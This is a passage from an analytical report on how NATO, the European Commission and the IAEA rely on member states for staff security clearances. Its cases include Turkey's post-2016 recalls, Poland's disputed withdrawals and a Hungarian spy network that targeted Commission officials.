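Scaparrotti's figure is the firmest, because he gave it in public under his own name. It is lower than the Turkish official's 400 probably because he counted only officers who worked for him, not the delegation in Brussels or posts elsewhere. According to DW's *NATO* (2016), he said that the number of Turkish officers had fallen by about half and that about half of the empty posts had been filled. The departures left everyone else with more work. "I had talented, capable people here," he said, according to Military Times' *NATO commander says 150 Turkish officers have left post coup* (2016).

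For a time Turkey's military representatives did not attend meetings at headquarters. A NATO official told Reuters that Turkey had notified the alliance of the changes and that the two sides had discussed them at a senior level. The alliance does not seem to have had a say in them. Press reports describe recalls, suspensions and dismissals, but not whether Turkey also cancelled each officer's clearance. Turkey had little need to, because these officers were seconded staff whose government could end their postings, and an officer with no post has no need-to-know. Withdrawing a clearance matters more for a civilian whom NATO hired directly, because the home state cannot order that person home.

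### Turkey's case against the officers

The Turkish government blamed the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States, and said it was removing them from the armed forces. On 20 November 2016 Erdogan asked journalists how "a terrorist soldier" who had plotted a coup could be employed in NATO (Carmichael, 2016, *Turkish NATO officers ask for asylum*, AFP).

The accusation had some basis. Several top air force generals had taken part in the coup attempt, and ordinary vetting is poor at finding a secret network inside an officer corps. But Erdogan's remark was about the officers as a group, and membership in a network has to be established for each person. Turkey recalled 149 envoys at once, about ten weeks after the coup attempt, which suggests that it was working from a list and had not finished investigating each of them.

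Some of the officers called the recalls a "witch-hunt" and thought that Turkey ordered them partly because it wanted closer ties with Russia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Turkey’s NATO Delegation Decimated After Mass Firings*. They had an obvious interest in saying so. *Purged Turkish officers want NATO support* (Schultz, 2016) notes that Scaparrotti suggested they were innocent. He could judge how they had done their jobs, but he had no way of knowing whom they had met in Turkey.

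The European Court of Human Rights has since faulted Turkish courts' handling of similar accusations against civilians. In December 2020 it found unanimously that Turkey had violated a man's rights to a fair trial and to private life, according to AEA-EAL's *ECHR Chamber judgment in case Pişkin v. Turkey, December 15, 2020* (2020), a note by a European lawyers' association. His employer had dismissed him over alleged links with a terrorist organization, and no court had effectively reviewed the dismissal. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal*, from an outlet run by Turkish exiles, describes a similar ruling on Mehmet Kandemir, who had worked at a state research centre for information security. Neither case concerned a NATO officer, and an accusation that a court fails to test may still be true. But the rulings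 give little reason to assume that anyone carefully checked the evidence against the NATO officers.

### Officers who refused to go home

Turkey dismissed and jailed some of the officers who returned. It revoked the passports of those who stayed away, froze their bank accounts and arrested members of their families, according to the American magazine. In *Stand up to Erdogan*, an opinion piece for DW, Hofmann (2016) wrote that high-ranking officers had to hand in their passports and travel on papers valid only for the journey home. The chief of the Turkish army had assured Scaparrotti that the officers would be treated well.

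In August 2016 an officer on a NATO assignment in the United States asked for asylum, the first such case known in that country, according to another Reuters report that the Atlantic Council excerpted. The 38 to 40 applicants in Germany ranged from non-commissioned officers to colonels, and DW reported that close to 60 people in Germany had refused to return. On 18 November NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, confirmed that some officers had applied for asylum in the countries where they were working. He said each ally would decide on the requests it received and Turkey would decide who filled the Turkish posts, according to remarks published by the Atlantic Council.

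The refusals to return also created a security problem. An official told DW that allies were following developments attentively, since some of those refusing had held critical positions with access to important information. They still remembered what they had read, and they were hiding from the state that would normally have provided their aftercare. Their frozen accounts and the danger to their relatives left them open to pressure, and any host state that wanted to monitor them had to do so without Turkey's files.

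### The night entry in Warsaw

The Polish case concerned one officer, Colonel Krzysztof Dusza, who headed the Counter Intelligence Centre of Excellence in Warsaw. Poland and Slovakia ran and funded the centre together. Centres of excellence are research and training institutes that work alongside NATO, usually with its accreditation, but belong to the countries that fund them. The Warsaw centre had opened in October 2015 and was not yet accredited. That autumn the conservative Law and Justice party won Poland's election and began to replace senior officials.

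At 1:30 a.m. on 18 December 2015, officials from the defence ministry and the military counter-intelligence service arrived at the centre's temporary offices with military police. They used a duplicate key, according to a summary of a report in *The Guardian* by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The night staff called Dusza, but the people inside kept him out. According to Defense One (2015), he later said that the officials had tried to enter certain rooms, but the military police had refused to help because the rooms were sealed.

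According to the Associated Press' *Poland's new government changes head of NATO experts' office in night raid* (2015), ministry spokesman Bartłomiej Misiewicz said that Dusza had ignored a dismissal order the week before and could not stay in the post because he had recently lost his access to classified information. The loss of access would have been reason enough to dismiss the colonel, but the Polish state itself had just taken that access away. The government replaced him with someone loyal to the new leadership.

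Dusza told AFP that the entry was illegal (*New Polish authorities raid NATO spy centre, fire staff*, 2015). Tomasz Siemoniak, defence minister in the previous government, called it an "absolute scandal". Poland was supposed to consult NATO and Slovakia before changing the management, but neither NATO nor Slovak officials could confirm that it had. NATO declined to take sides, saying in a statement quoted by bne IntelliNews' *Poland enforces staff changes at Nato centre via midnight raid* that the matter was for the Polish authorities and that the centres "are not Nato bodies".

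That was correct, but Slovakia was a partner in the centre, and Poland held all the means of control. As Dusza's home state, Poland could end his access, and as the host state, it could send military police to the centre.

The ministry later defended the entry as lawful, according to *A Digest of Political, Economic, Cultural and Historical News from Poland*, which quotes it. The ministry said that the officers had stolen confidential papers and kept documents about their collaboration with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It also said that prosecutors had charged Dusza and General Piotr Pytel, a former head of military counter-intelligence, with collaborating with the FSB. The ministry was defending its own conduct, and the charges did not establish guilt. The centre is now in Kraków, and Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2023) describes it as the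 alliance's focal point for expertise in military counter-intelligence.

### A Polish court overturns a withdrawal

Poland's next disputed withdrawal came after a change of government. In July 2024, under Prime Minister Donald Tusk, the military counter-intelligence service revoked the clearance of Sławomir Cenckiewicz, a historian close to the opposition Law and Justice party. The prime minister's office confirmed the decision. Neither body gave an official reason, but Polish media reported that he had failed to mention medical treatment on his vetting questionnaire.

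Cenckiewicz challenged the withdrawal in an administrative court, which nobody can do inside NATO. On 17 June 2025 the court in Warsaw ruled in his favour in eight judgments, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish PM seeks to prevent new president's security chief from having security* (2025). The government appealed. In August the new president, Karol Nawrocki, an opponent of Tusk, made Cenckiewicz head of the National Security Bureau, which advises the president on defence. The government still denied Cenckiewicz access to classified material.

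On 15 April 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court rejected the government's appeal, but the ruling did not settle the dispute (Notes from Poland, 2026). Cenckiewicz maintains that he never lost his access. A spokesman for the security services said that they must now assess him again and would take into account the criminal case against him. Prosecutors accuse him of helping a former defence minister to unlawfully declassify military plans to discredit Tusk before the 2023 election.

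After 21 months and two rulings, the question went back to the services that had decided against him. A court probably can't reasonably go further, since it can find that a decision was badly made but can't promise that the person is safe to trust with secrets. The case is also hard for an outsider to judge. Concealing something on a questionnaire is a ground for refusal under NATO's own criteria, and the criminal charge is serious, but the government also gained from weakening a rival's office. The withdrawal could have been both justified and politically useful, and a NATO command notified of it would not learn about the grounds or the political gain.

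### No appeal inside NATO

A NATO body must comply with a clearance withdrawal at once. Van Achter, in *Wrongful withdrawal of security clearance does not invalidate termination of NATO appointment*, explains that if NATO itself employs the person, it must also end the appointment when the home state withdraws the clearance or does not renew it.

A NATO employee who is dismissed after losing a clearance can challenge the dismissal, but not the government's decision to withdraw the clearance. In June 1970 the NATO Appeals Board, which heard staff disputes, held in *Decision No. 18* that it had no competence to review decisions by the authorities of member states. The case concerned an official who had lost a clearance and then a job. In January 2014 the board held that a dismissal remains lawful even if the government later restores the clearance, because the only question is whether the dismissal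 was lawful on the day it took effect. Van Achter thought that the employee's only remedy in that situation was to apply for reinstatement, and to appeal if NATO refused.

Few people challenge the withdrawal of a clearance at the NATO Administrative Tribunal. The tribunal's *Judgments by Category*, an index of rulings since 2013, lists at least two dismissals under withdrawal of clearance, cases 2014/1032 and 2015/1044, among several dozen over matters such as redundancy and sick leave. Withdrawals may be rare, or staff may know that the tribunal cannot review a government's decision. Seconded officers would normally have to complain in their own country, where a Turkish colonel had little prospect of success in 2016.

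The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in the case of a man who lost his job after losing his clearance, because no tribunal had examined all the relevant facts and law, according to a summary by Lexploria, a legal research service. The court contrasted this with the earlier case of a Mr Regner, whose judges could read every classified document behind the decision, question the reasons for keeping papers secret, and order disclosure. They could also look beyond the arguments he had made and decide whether the revocation was justified.

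An appeal body at NATO would need the same powers over a member government, which would have to hand over its file. The judges would need clearances to read it, and under the present system their home states would grant them. If the state whose decision was under appeal had a judge on the panel, it would grant that judge's clearance. The body would also need a rule for governments that refuse to produce anything. Treating silence as a failure to justify the withdrawal would defeat a government that had a good reason but a source to protect, while accepting silence as sufficient would make the appeal useless against the governments it was meant to restrain.

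Governments have further reasons to resist. A ruling for the employee would amount to a public finding by allies that a member had abused its security service or got its facts wrong. It would also leave the command giving secrets, including some of that member's own, to a person whom the member had declared unsafe. Every government can imagine such a ruling against itself. NATO's staff do have contact with national authorities about individuals, but the job description in NATO's *Officer Personnel Security* refers to "supporting national investigations" and gives the officer no power to question the result.

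A smaller reform would leave the clearance decision to the home state and change only how NATO responds to a withdrawal. The alliance could hold the post open for a year, move the employee to unclassified work, or reinstate anyone whose clearance the home state restores. This would not require a judge to read a secret file, and it would have answered the complaint in the 2014 case. It would not help an officer whose government never restores the clearance.

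### Who is left after a purge

If the roughly 150 departures Scaparrotti reported were half of the total, Turkey had had about 300 officers in his commands. About 75 of the posts had been refilled by December 2016, leaving about 225 officers in place, a third of them chosen after the coup attempt. The government had decided to keep the rest, so within five months every Turkish officer there had passed a political test that NATO did not set and could not inspect.

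None of this shows that the newcomers were disloyal to the alliance, and Turkey remained a member. But an officer can be loyal to both a president and the allies only while the president is on the allies' side. A government that meant to work against its allies could use the same procedure to keep its agents cleared and remove the people most likely to warn those allies. The officers who stayed would also have seen what happened to their colleagues' families, and might hesitate to report their own government.

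Some evidence suggests that the Turkish purge affected people close to Turkey's allies. *U.S.: Turkish military purge hurts battle against IS* (2016) reports that in July 2016 two senior American officials, the intelligence director James Clapper and General Joseph Votel, said the purge had removed many officers who had helped the United States against Islamic State, and that some were in jail. This does not prove that Turkey singled them out, because Americans would naturally notice the loss of the officers they knew best.

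When a home state withdraws one officer's clearance, the commander should comply even if he is free not to, because the state may know something he doesn't and losing one officer does little harm. But if commanders comply 150 times, a government can rebuild its whole presence in the alliance. The organization's main clues are the number and timing of the withdrawals, since dozens in a few weeks are unlikely to result from dozens of separate discoveries.

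A command can withhold documents from a new officer it doubts, but it cannot keep the officer he replaced. If it withheld documents from every replacement a member sent, it would be treating that member as the allies treated Portugal. In 2016 the allies showed no wish to do that to Turkey, which had the second-largest army in the alliance.

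## The European Union, Britain's departure and Hungary's intelligence officers

In the European Union the home state also does the vetting, but the Union's institutions then make their own formal decision. The cases of Britain and Hungary show how much protection this adds. Britain left on friendly terms, and British nationals stayed on the staff in Brussels. Hungary remained a member while its foreign intelligence service tried to recruit Hungarians working for the European Commission, the Union's executive body.

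### Two decisions about one official

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets the clearance rules for its staff. Each department lists the posts that need access to information classified EU Confidential or higher. Before someone takes up such a post, the Commission's security office sends them a questionnaire written by the national security authority of the state "under whose nationality" they joined the staff. The official fills it in and consents to a security investigation, and the security office forwards the questionnaire to that authority with the level of access required. Anyone who refuses consent cannot have the post.

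The national authority investigates under its own law and sends back an overall assessment. If the authority knows of nothing adverse, the Commission may authorise access for up to five years. If the authority knows of something adverse, the Commission must inform the official, who can ask the security office for a hearing. As at the European Parliament, the security office can ask the national authority to clarify, but must refuse access if the authority confirms its assessment. The authority explains only as much as its law allows. The Commission must also withdraw an existing authorisation if the home state withdraws its assurance and confirms the adverse information.

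The Commission, like a NATO command in ordinary circumstances, can therefore be stricter than the home state but not more lenient.

Experts whom governments second to the Commission go through a shorter process. They bring a clearance from home, and the Commission authorises them to the same level for the length of the assignment. Under the rules, the Commission "may" authorise its own staff but "will" authorise seconded experts. The commissioners, one from each state, need no clearance and have access by virtue of their office after a briefing.

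The table compares the Commission's rules with NATO's directive of 2020.

| Point | NATO | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Longest validity | Ten years, or seven for Cosmic Top Secret | Five years |
| Home state does not answer a renewal request | Access normally ends when the clearance expires | Access can continue for up to 12 months, then the official moves to other work |
| Access without a full investigation | The head of a NATO body can allow it in an emergency | Six months at most, after consulting the home state, and never for Top Secret |
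| Challenge to the investigation | Under the home state's law | Under the home state's law |
| Who must receive a concern about a cleared person | The home state | The home state |

If an official's home state turns hostile and stops answering requests to renew a clearance, the Commission can extend the existing authorisation for up to a year, provided it has received nothing adverse within two months of asking. After that, it must move the official to work that does not involve classified information. A government can therefore still remove a loyal official from classified work by not replying, but the extension delays this.

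The reporting rules have the same weakness as NATO's. If the Commission learns that a cleared official poses a security risk, it must notify the official's national authority. An EU body that takes on an official from another EU body must also tell that authority about the change of employer.

### Staff unions object to 15 national procedures

EU staff unions had warned about this arrangement long before. In May 1998 the member governments agreed that national authorities would vet officials of the Council of Ministers, where the governments meet, if they had access to particularly sensitive information. The governments were preparing for the planned arrival in January 2000 of 60 officials who administered Schengen, the area without internal border checks, and handled police and defence information. Neligan (1998), in the Brussels weekly *European Voice*, described the reaction of Union Syndicale,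 the largest staff union.

The staff union objected first to unequal treatment. The EU then had 15 member states, each with its own rules and criteria for clearances, and only six guaranteed a right to appeal against a refusal. Two officials with the same job and similar backgrounds could get different results because of their nationalities, and the one who was refused might never learn why.

The second objection was that governments would gain influence over who worked for the Council. Critics thought some governments would use vetting to block people with different political views. They pointed to Spain, Portugal and Greece, which had recently been under authoritarian rule and, they said, still held detailed files on most senior officials. The unions asked for a single EU procedure that gave people a full right of appeal and told them why they had been refused. Neligan thought they had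 little chance of getting it, because most governments were protective of their right to vet senior civil servants.

He was right about the main demand. Under the Commission's 2015 decision, the national law of each of the 27 member states still governs both the investigation and any appeal against its result. Commission officials did gain the right to ask for a hearing and to appeal against the Commission's own decision under the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment law for its officials. That appeal probably achieves little when the dispute is with the home state, because the Commission must follow a confirmed refusal.

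In March 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to give all EU institutions common rules on information security, though national authorities would still have investigated staff. A companion regulation on cybersecurity became law in December 2023, but by then the information-security proposal had not. In March 2026 Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, called for clear rules on clearances for EU staff and described the subject as still a grey zone, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, summarising a Politico report.

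A common right of appeal and a common list of grounds for refusal would reduce the inequality the unions object to, without a new vetting office. These changes would do little about the unions' other objection, political influence, because the government would still choose what to put in the file.

### Britain leaves

Britain left the Union on 31 January 2020. The Commission's 2015 decision defines a clearance as a statement by an authority of a member state, and its chapter on personnel has no provision for a state that leaves. Under the withdrawal agreement, most EU law continued to apply to Britain during a transition period until the end of 2020, so the British authorities could presumably keep vetting EU staff for another eleven months. After that, officials who had joined the staff as British nationals had no national authority that met the definition.

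The EU Staff Regulations normally require officials to be nationals of a member state and allow an institution to make them resign if they cease to be. In March 2018 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, promised British officials that the Commission would not use this power, except in particular cases such as a conflict of interest. His promise did not settle who would vet them in future.

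The withdrawal agreement kept EU protection rules in force for the classified information that Britain had received before the transition ended. A separate agreement on classified information, concluded together with the trade agreement, has applied since 2021. It commits each side to protect the other's secrets and to show them only to people who need to know them and, where the classification level requires it, hold a clearance. It lets Britain go on clearing British officials who read EU documents in London, but does not make Britain responsible for vetting the EU's own staff.

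Suppose a British lawyer at the Commission received a five-year authorisation on 1 December 2019. Nothing in the decision's personnel chapter would have ended it when Britain left, so it could have run until 1 December 2024. To renew it, the Commission would have had to send her questionnaire to the member state under whose nationality she joined the staff, but Britain was no longer a member. If she had since become a Belgian citizen, the Commission might have turned to Belgium. The decision does not clearly allow this, and Belgium would have needed British help to check her early life.

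The Commission does not seem to have published what it did in such cases. It is unclear how many officials were affected, or whether the Commission asked London to confirm existing clearances, let them expire, relied on second nationalities or moved people to posts that did not involve secrets.

The gap probably did little harm. Britain remained in NATO, where most EU states still accept its clearances, and it had no obvious reason to protect a spy in the Commission. If a state left on hostile terms, the Commission would face the same gap with more at stake. That state's nationals could hold valid authorisations for up to five years, and the Commission would have no authority it could trust with a warning about them. It could still end officials' access by deciding that they no longer had a need-to-know, but only one person at a time or for a whole nationality at once.

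### Diplomats who recruited for Budapest

Unlike Britain, Hungary stayed in the Union, and in the 2010s its intelligence officers spied on the Commission. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) gave the first detailed account. Szabolcs Panyi reports for Direkt36, a Hungarian investigative outlet that worked with the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* and German partners. He interviewed more than a dozen people, almost all of whom spoke anonymously, including former insiders of the Information Office (Hungary's foreign intelligence service) and Commission officials it had approached.

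The events took place between 2012 and 2018, when Viktor Orbán's government was in conflict with the Commission over media freedom, the courts and the misuse of EU money. The Information Office wanted early warning of measures against Hungary. According to a source familiar with its work, it treated every Hungarian at the Commission who might have intelligence value as a recruitment target. It looked these people up in state databases and public sources, then chose whom to approach. About half a dozen of its officers worked under diplomatic cover at Hungary's Permanent Representation, the country's mission to the EU in Brussels.

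Officials told Panyi about three approaches that show the method. In early 2014 a Commission official travelled to Budapest for what he thought was a consultation at the foreign ministry. The organisers moved the meeting to a café in a shopping mall, where one person turned up, appealed to him as a fellow Hungarian and asked for internal Commission documents. He refused and left. Another official met a friendly diplomat, whom Panyi calls V., several times between 2015 and 2017, usually in parks. V. eventually asked the official to sign an agreement to become a secret collaborator and offered funding for an organisation the official cared about, but the official declined. In early 2016 a third diplomat tried to find out from an official who was shaping the Commission's economic recommendations. The diplomat knew so little about the subject that the official advised colleagues to stay away.

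The officers also wanted to influence what the Commission wrote. One source said the officers had told Hungarian staff which passages to rewrite or remove from reports and drafts.

Member states routinely and legally collect information in Brussels by talking to people. Gerhard Conrad, a former German intelligence officer, headed the EU's intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, from 2016 to 2020. He told Panyi's German partners that a diplomat who pays for information or asks someone to sign a recruitment paper breaks the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

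V. headed the network, and its security was poor. Budapest sometimes demanded answers within a day, so officers sent ordinary text messages to their contacts. Some EU employees reported V., and in 2017 his exposure brought down the network. The following year the Hungarian government dismissed the Information Office's entire top leadership.

Panyi could not establish how many Hungarians agreed to help. Most of the people who talked to him had refused, and anyone who accepted would have every reason to stay silent. Anyone who accepted while holding an authorisation would also have kept it unless Budapest, which was recruiting them, objected.

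### An intelligence officer in an EU security department

In 2013 and 2014, one of the officers, whom Panyi calls E., handled security matters at the Hungarian mission and kept asking Hungarian officials to meet for coffee and introduce their colleagues. A source told Panyi that E.'s task was to find out which Hungarians worked in useful fields. The Information Office then sent E. as a seconded national expert to a counter-intelligence unit in one of the EU's security departments.

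Two Hungarian officials at the Commission recognised the name and wrote to its security department. A staff member there telephoned one of them and said that the matter was not considered serious, that E. had not worked on anything of interest to Hungary, and that the secondment would end in a few days. The other official, who had met E. for coffee, thought the department had taken the report too lightly, because E. had gained access to the EU's internal security system, including the personnel database. At the press briefing of 9 October 2025, a journalist asked why nobody had checked E.'s background. The spokesperson had no information on this, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 09/10/2025* (2025).

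If the account is accurate, the secondment could have happened without anyone breaking the Commission's 2015 decision. Hungary supplied the expert, and the decision required only a Hungarian clearance, which an officer of the Hungarian service could easily have obtained. The Commission could have protected itself only by declining the secondment or by finding out more from Belgium, the host state.

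The same arrangement exposes loyal officials. One Commission official told Panyi that the Union "paints a target on its own people" when it sends their papers home for vetting, because a hostile state learns which of its citizens work on the most sensitive files. The decision supports this, since the national authority receives each official's questionnaire and the level of access the post requires. It does not show that a national authority passes this information to its country's spies, but the same government controls both, and the Information Office was already searching state databases for Hungarians in Brussels.

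The union critics of 1998 worried that governments would use old files to keep people out. Nobody has reported that Hungary refused clearances for political reasons. Panyi's account suggests that its government was more interested in officials already working in EU institutions.

### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission announced an internal group to examine the allegations on the day of the press briefing. Olivér Várhelyi, now the commissioner for health and animal welfare, had headed the Hungarian mission from 2015 to 2019. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked him whether he had known of the recruitment attempts. He said he had not, according to CE Report's *European Commission addresses alleged Hungarian spy activity*, an interview with the Commission's spokesman, Balázs Ujvári.

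On 8 May 2026 Ujvári announced that the Commission had found no serious security breach and could not attribute individual responsibility, as Agence Europe's *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary* (2026) reported. The findings were more specific than the announcement. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and anti-fraud, had led the inquiry, and a document dated April 2026 that summarised it for members of the European Parliament reached Politico and Euronews in early July. Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) gives the main points from Politico's report:

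- Between 2013 and 2016 Hungary's intelligence services sent several officers to the mission in Brussels.
- They were discreet at first, but became much more open from 2015 until Hungarians working for the EU knew about them, which seems to have made them less effective.
- They approached Commission officials of Hungarian nationality and tried to collect detailed information on subjects of interest to the Hungarian government, a mission that appeared to go beyond normal diplomatic work.
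- To the Commission's knowledge, the activity stopped in 2016.
- With the "limited tools currently available to the Commission", it could not attribute responsibility to anyone other than the officers themselves.
- The Commission knew of no serious security breach.

The document confirmed for the first time that the Commission accepted the core of Panyi's story, but the dates do not match. Panyi's source described meetings with V. until 2017, the year V. was exposed, while Euronews' *Leaked EU document confirms Hungarian spy ring, renews pressure on Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026) gives the period as 2012 to 2018. The Commission may have counted only what it could confirm.

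The finding on security breaches is weak evidence that little was lost. The Commission cannot search homes, seize telephones or compel Hungarian officers to answer questions, and it waited years before it asked any. Estonian police found the memory sticks in Herman Simm's house because Estonia wanted to know what he had taken. In the Brussels case, by contrast, the people with the records worked for the government under suspicion until a month after the inquiry's report.

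Várhelyi has consistently denied involvement. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he told members of the European Parliament that neither the Hungarian service nor any other had ever approached him. Panyi's sources said that Várhelyi had given talks on EU affairs to the Information Office's leaders, but they did not claim that he took part in the covert operations. Panyi concluded that Várhelyi, as ambassador, almost certainly knew that intelligence officers were working at his mission.

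Várhelyi's appointment in 2019 also shows how little vetting commissioners receive. According to Euronews (2025), Ujvári said that the allegations did not exist when Várhelyi obtained his security clearance, and that all commissioners undergo security screening and a parliamentary hearing. Under the 2015 decision, however, commissioners have access to classified information because of their office. Any screening before his appointment would have depended largely on Hungary, which had nominated him.

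Dozens of members of the European Parliament demanded Várhelyi's resignation in the autumn of 2025. LB.ua's *Витік документа ЄС підтвердив наявність угорської шпигунської мережі* (2026), which summarised Euronews, reports that the centre-right European People's Party, to which von der Leyen belongs, blocked a parliamentary committee of inquiry. The party argued that an attack on Várhelyi during the Hungarian election campaign could help Orbán. Orbán lost the election in April 2026. His successor as prime minister, Péter Magyar, who once worked under Várhelyi as a diplomat, has said that the commissioner is hiding the full truth.

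### What the foreign minister told Moscow

A second Hungarian affair broke in March 2026, when *The Washington Post* reported that the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, regularly telephoned his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, during breaks in EU meetings and told him what ministers were discussing. *Szijjártó confirmed that he called Lavrov during closed-door EU meetings*, an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, reports his reply that he spoke to the Russian, American, Turkish, Israeli and Serbian ministers before and after Council meetings and that this was ordinary diplomacy. He denied breaking any security rule and said ministers did not discuss classified matters at these meetings.

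VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, published the transcript of a call from 30 August 2024. In it, Szijjártó told Lavrov what Lithuania's foreign minister had argued at a meeting of EU foreign ministers the day before about how much European energy purchases contributed to Russia's missiles. The transcript shows that he described a closed discussion about Russia to the Russian government. It does not by itself show that he passed on a classified document, so it is consistent with his defence.

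As at NATO, clearances have almost no effect on what ministers do, and the Commission's rules also exempt people from the clearance requirement if their functions entitle them to access under national law. The Council could classify more of its discussions. Five diplomats and officials suggested classifying more documents, because a leak would then automatically lead to an investigation and severe penalties. That might deter officials and members of parliament, but it would not have stopped a minister whose own government supported him.

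Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that he and others had suspected Hungary of passing on details of closed meetings long before the newspaper reports, according to the Kyiv Post. *Hungary Rejects EU Claims of Information Leaked to Russia*, in The European Conservative, reports that the Hungarian government rejected the claims of leaks and that a Commission spokesperson called them "greatly concerning".

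### How the partners held information back

According to Politico, the EU was limiting the flow of confidential material to Hungary by March 2026, and leaders were holding more of their discussions in smaller groups. Diplomats said there would be no formal response because it could affect the election on 12 April, according to the part of the report reprinted in Aravot's *EU limits sensitive data sharing with Hungary over Russia leak fears* (2026).

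Smaller groups could not replace the Council. One diplomat told the Kyiv Independent that "there is no way to exclude Hungary", because only formal meetings can take decisions and they always include all 27 members. By contrast, when Portugal withdrew from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group in 1974, the other members could carry on without it. EU governments could prepare a decision without Hungary, but they had to show it the result before adopting it.

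Intelligence was easier to withhold. Some governments had already restricted what they shared through INTCEN before the March revelations, and one senior diplomat feared that INTCEN's information could reach the Kremlin through Hungary, according to Dnes.bg. Belgium had separately limited what it shared with Hungary. *De Tijd* found that Hungary was officially still a "blue" country, or co-operative partner, but that Belgian services increasingly regarded it as "purple", somewhere between a partner and a "red" country such as Russia. Belgium no longer included Hungary and Slovakia in its first tier for sharing and mostly sent them low-risk reports that they could have obtained through NATO or the EU.

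*De Tijd* also reported that Belgian services continued joint work with the Information Office on Ukraine and the Balkans and rated it highly for its work with human sources, though they were sceptical of Hungarian reports on Russia and Ukraine. As of October 2025, nobody had produced concrete evidence that Hungarian intelligence had passed information to Moscow. Hungary was "purple" because of the Orbán government's policy towards the Kremlin, not because of the recruitment affair in Brussels.

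### After the change of government

Magyar's government took office on 12 May 2026, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. The government asked Péter Buda, a respected security specialist, to oversee all of Hungary's national security agencies. VSquare describes the changes as an attempt to rebuild trust at home and among allies. On 16 July Magyar announced an investigation into Szijjártó's relations with Russia, which involves classified foreign ministry documents, according to *Hungary launches probe into former foreign minister over alleged Russia ties* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026). Szijjártó had earlier dismissed parts of the press reports as "fake news". Two days before the announcement, he said he was leaving parliament to work for BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars.

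Neither the Commission's public conclusion nor the press accounts of its April document mention a re-examination of clearances that Hungary had issued. The Commission may have done one in secret. The 2015 decision does not require one, since it generally provides for a review only every five years. An authorisation that the Commission granted in April 2026, relying on the old government's assurance, could remain valid until April 2031.

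A re-examination would be easier now than at any time since the affair began. The Information Office should have records of whom it recruited, unless someone has destroyed them, and the government that controls it has a political interest in exposing its predecessor's conduct. The Commission could give Budapest a list of Hungarian officials with access to secrets and ask for a new investigation of each one. The Commission would also have to check the national experts whom the previous government lent it.

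A new Hungarian government could be tempted to treat everyone who rose under Orbán as a suspect, and officials who refused to spy might be investigated a second time because of their nationality. The Commission would again depend on Budapest's answers, which it could not check on its own. Belgium could search its own files on the network, and the officials who reported V. and E. could say whom else the officers had approached. This evidence would give the Commission something to compare with Hungary's answers.

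### A Commission unit with officers from six services

In July 2026 the Commission decided to create a permanent secretariat for its Security College, in which commissioners receive regular briefings on defence and intelligence. Carrer (2026), in *Von der Leyen mette il primo mattone dell’intelligence Ue*, called it a small but significant step for European intelligence and said trust between member states remained the difficulty. The unit has since begun work at the Commission's headquarters with staff from the intelligence services of six member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Von der Leyens neue Geheimdiensteinheit nimmt Arbeit auf*. Its head, Ilkka Salmi, has led both Finland's security service and INTCEN.

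The unit collects briefings that national services have already prepared and passes them to von der Leyen, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reports. It does not recruit sources or run operations. Later it is supposed to become a "watchtower" that assesses how new EU policies affect security. None of the reports describes a role for it in vetting staff, so the home state's part in clearances stays the same.

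Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, opposed the unit. She is in charge of INTCEN, which analyses intelligence for all 27 members, and thinks the new unit could duplicate its work. Adevărul's *Comisia Europeană și-a creat propria unitate de „spionaj”* reports that the heads of the national services had asked her for a single point of contact at EU level. Kallas told members of the European Parliament that the Union should get its intelligence from national services and not build a new structure to gather it alone. Fakti.bg's *Von der Leyen builds new intelligence unit in the European Commission* reports that the Commission had scaled back its plans in February 2026 after tension between Kallas and von der Leyen.

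In reply to a question from a Spanish member of the Parliament, von der Leyen said that procedures for exchanging intelligence with member states would not change and that the unit would work closely with the EU's existing intelligence bodies. This answers Kallas's complaint about duplication only if the unit keeps to that role. Kallas also has her own interest, because the Commission has been taking over work that her diplomatic service used to do.

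A small unit drawn from six services can be staffed by services that already trust one another, whereas INTCEN is open to every member, including one its partners suspect. None of the reports gives this advantage as the unit's purpose. The unit also relies on INTCEN's analyses, however, and these would be poorer if governments withheld material from INTCEN. The unit's officers remain on loan from their governments, and the Commission has not published the detailed rules on their access to classified information. If the Commission treats them as ordinary national experts, it will rely on clearances from the services that sent them, as it did with E.

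## The IAEA and other inspection bodies: limiting what staff can see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. These inspections, and the accounting behind them, are known as safeguards. The Agency hires people from rival states based on references and an oath, and it protects secrets mainly by collecting few of them and limiting who can see each one. Its own documents do not support the common claim that it relies on national clearances for ordinary staff, as NATO does.

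### What the Agency checks before it hires

NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* puts the staff at about 2,560 people from more than 125 countries. The Agency had about 245 full-time inspectors in 2010. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, a web page for applicants, the Agency verifies a recruit's academic qualifications and past employment, accepts degrees only from recognised institutions, and asks for references. If a candidate objects to contact with their current employer, the Agency does not contact that employer without permission. IAEA (2015), a recruitment brochure, also lists a medical examination.

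Inspectors see more sensitive material than most of their colleagues, but the published checks on them are hardly stricter. The IAEA's job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) states that candidates under serious consideration "may be subject to reference and background checks", without specifying who carries out the background check or what it covers. Neither the web page nor the brochure mentions a clearance from the recruit's home state.

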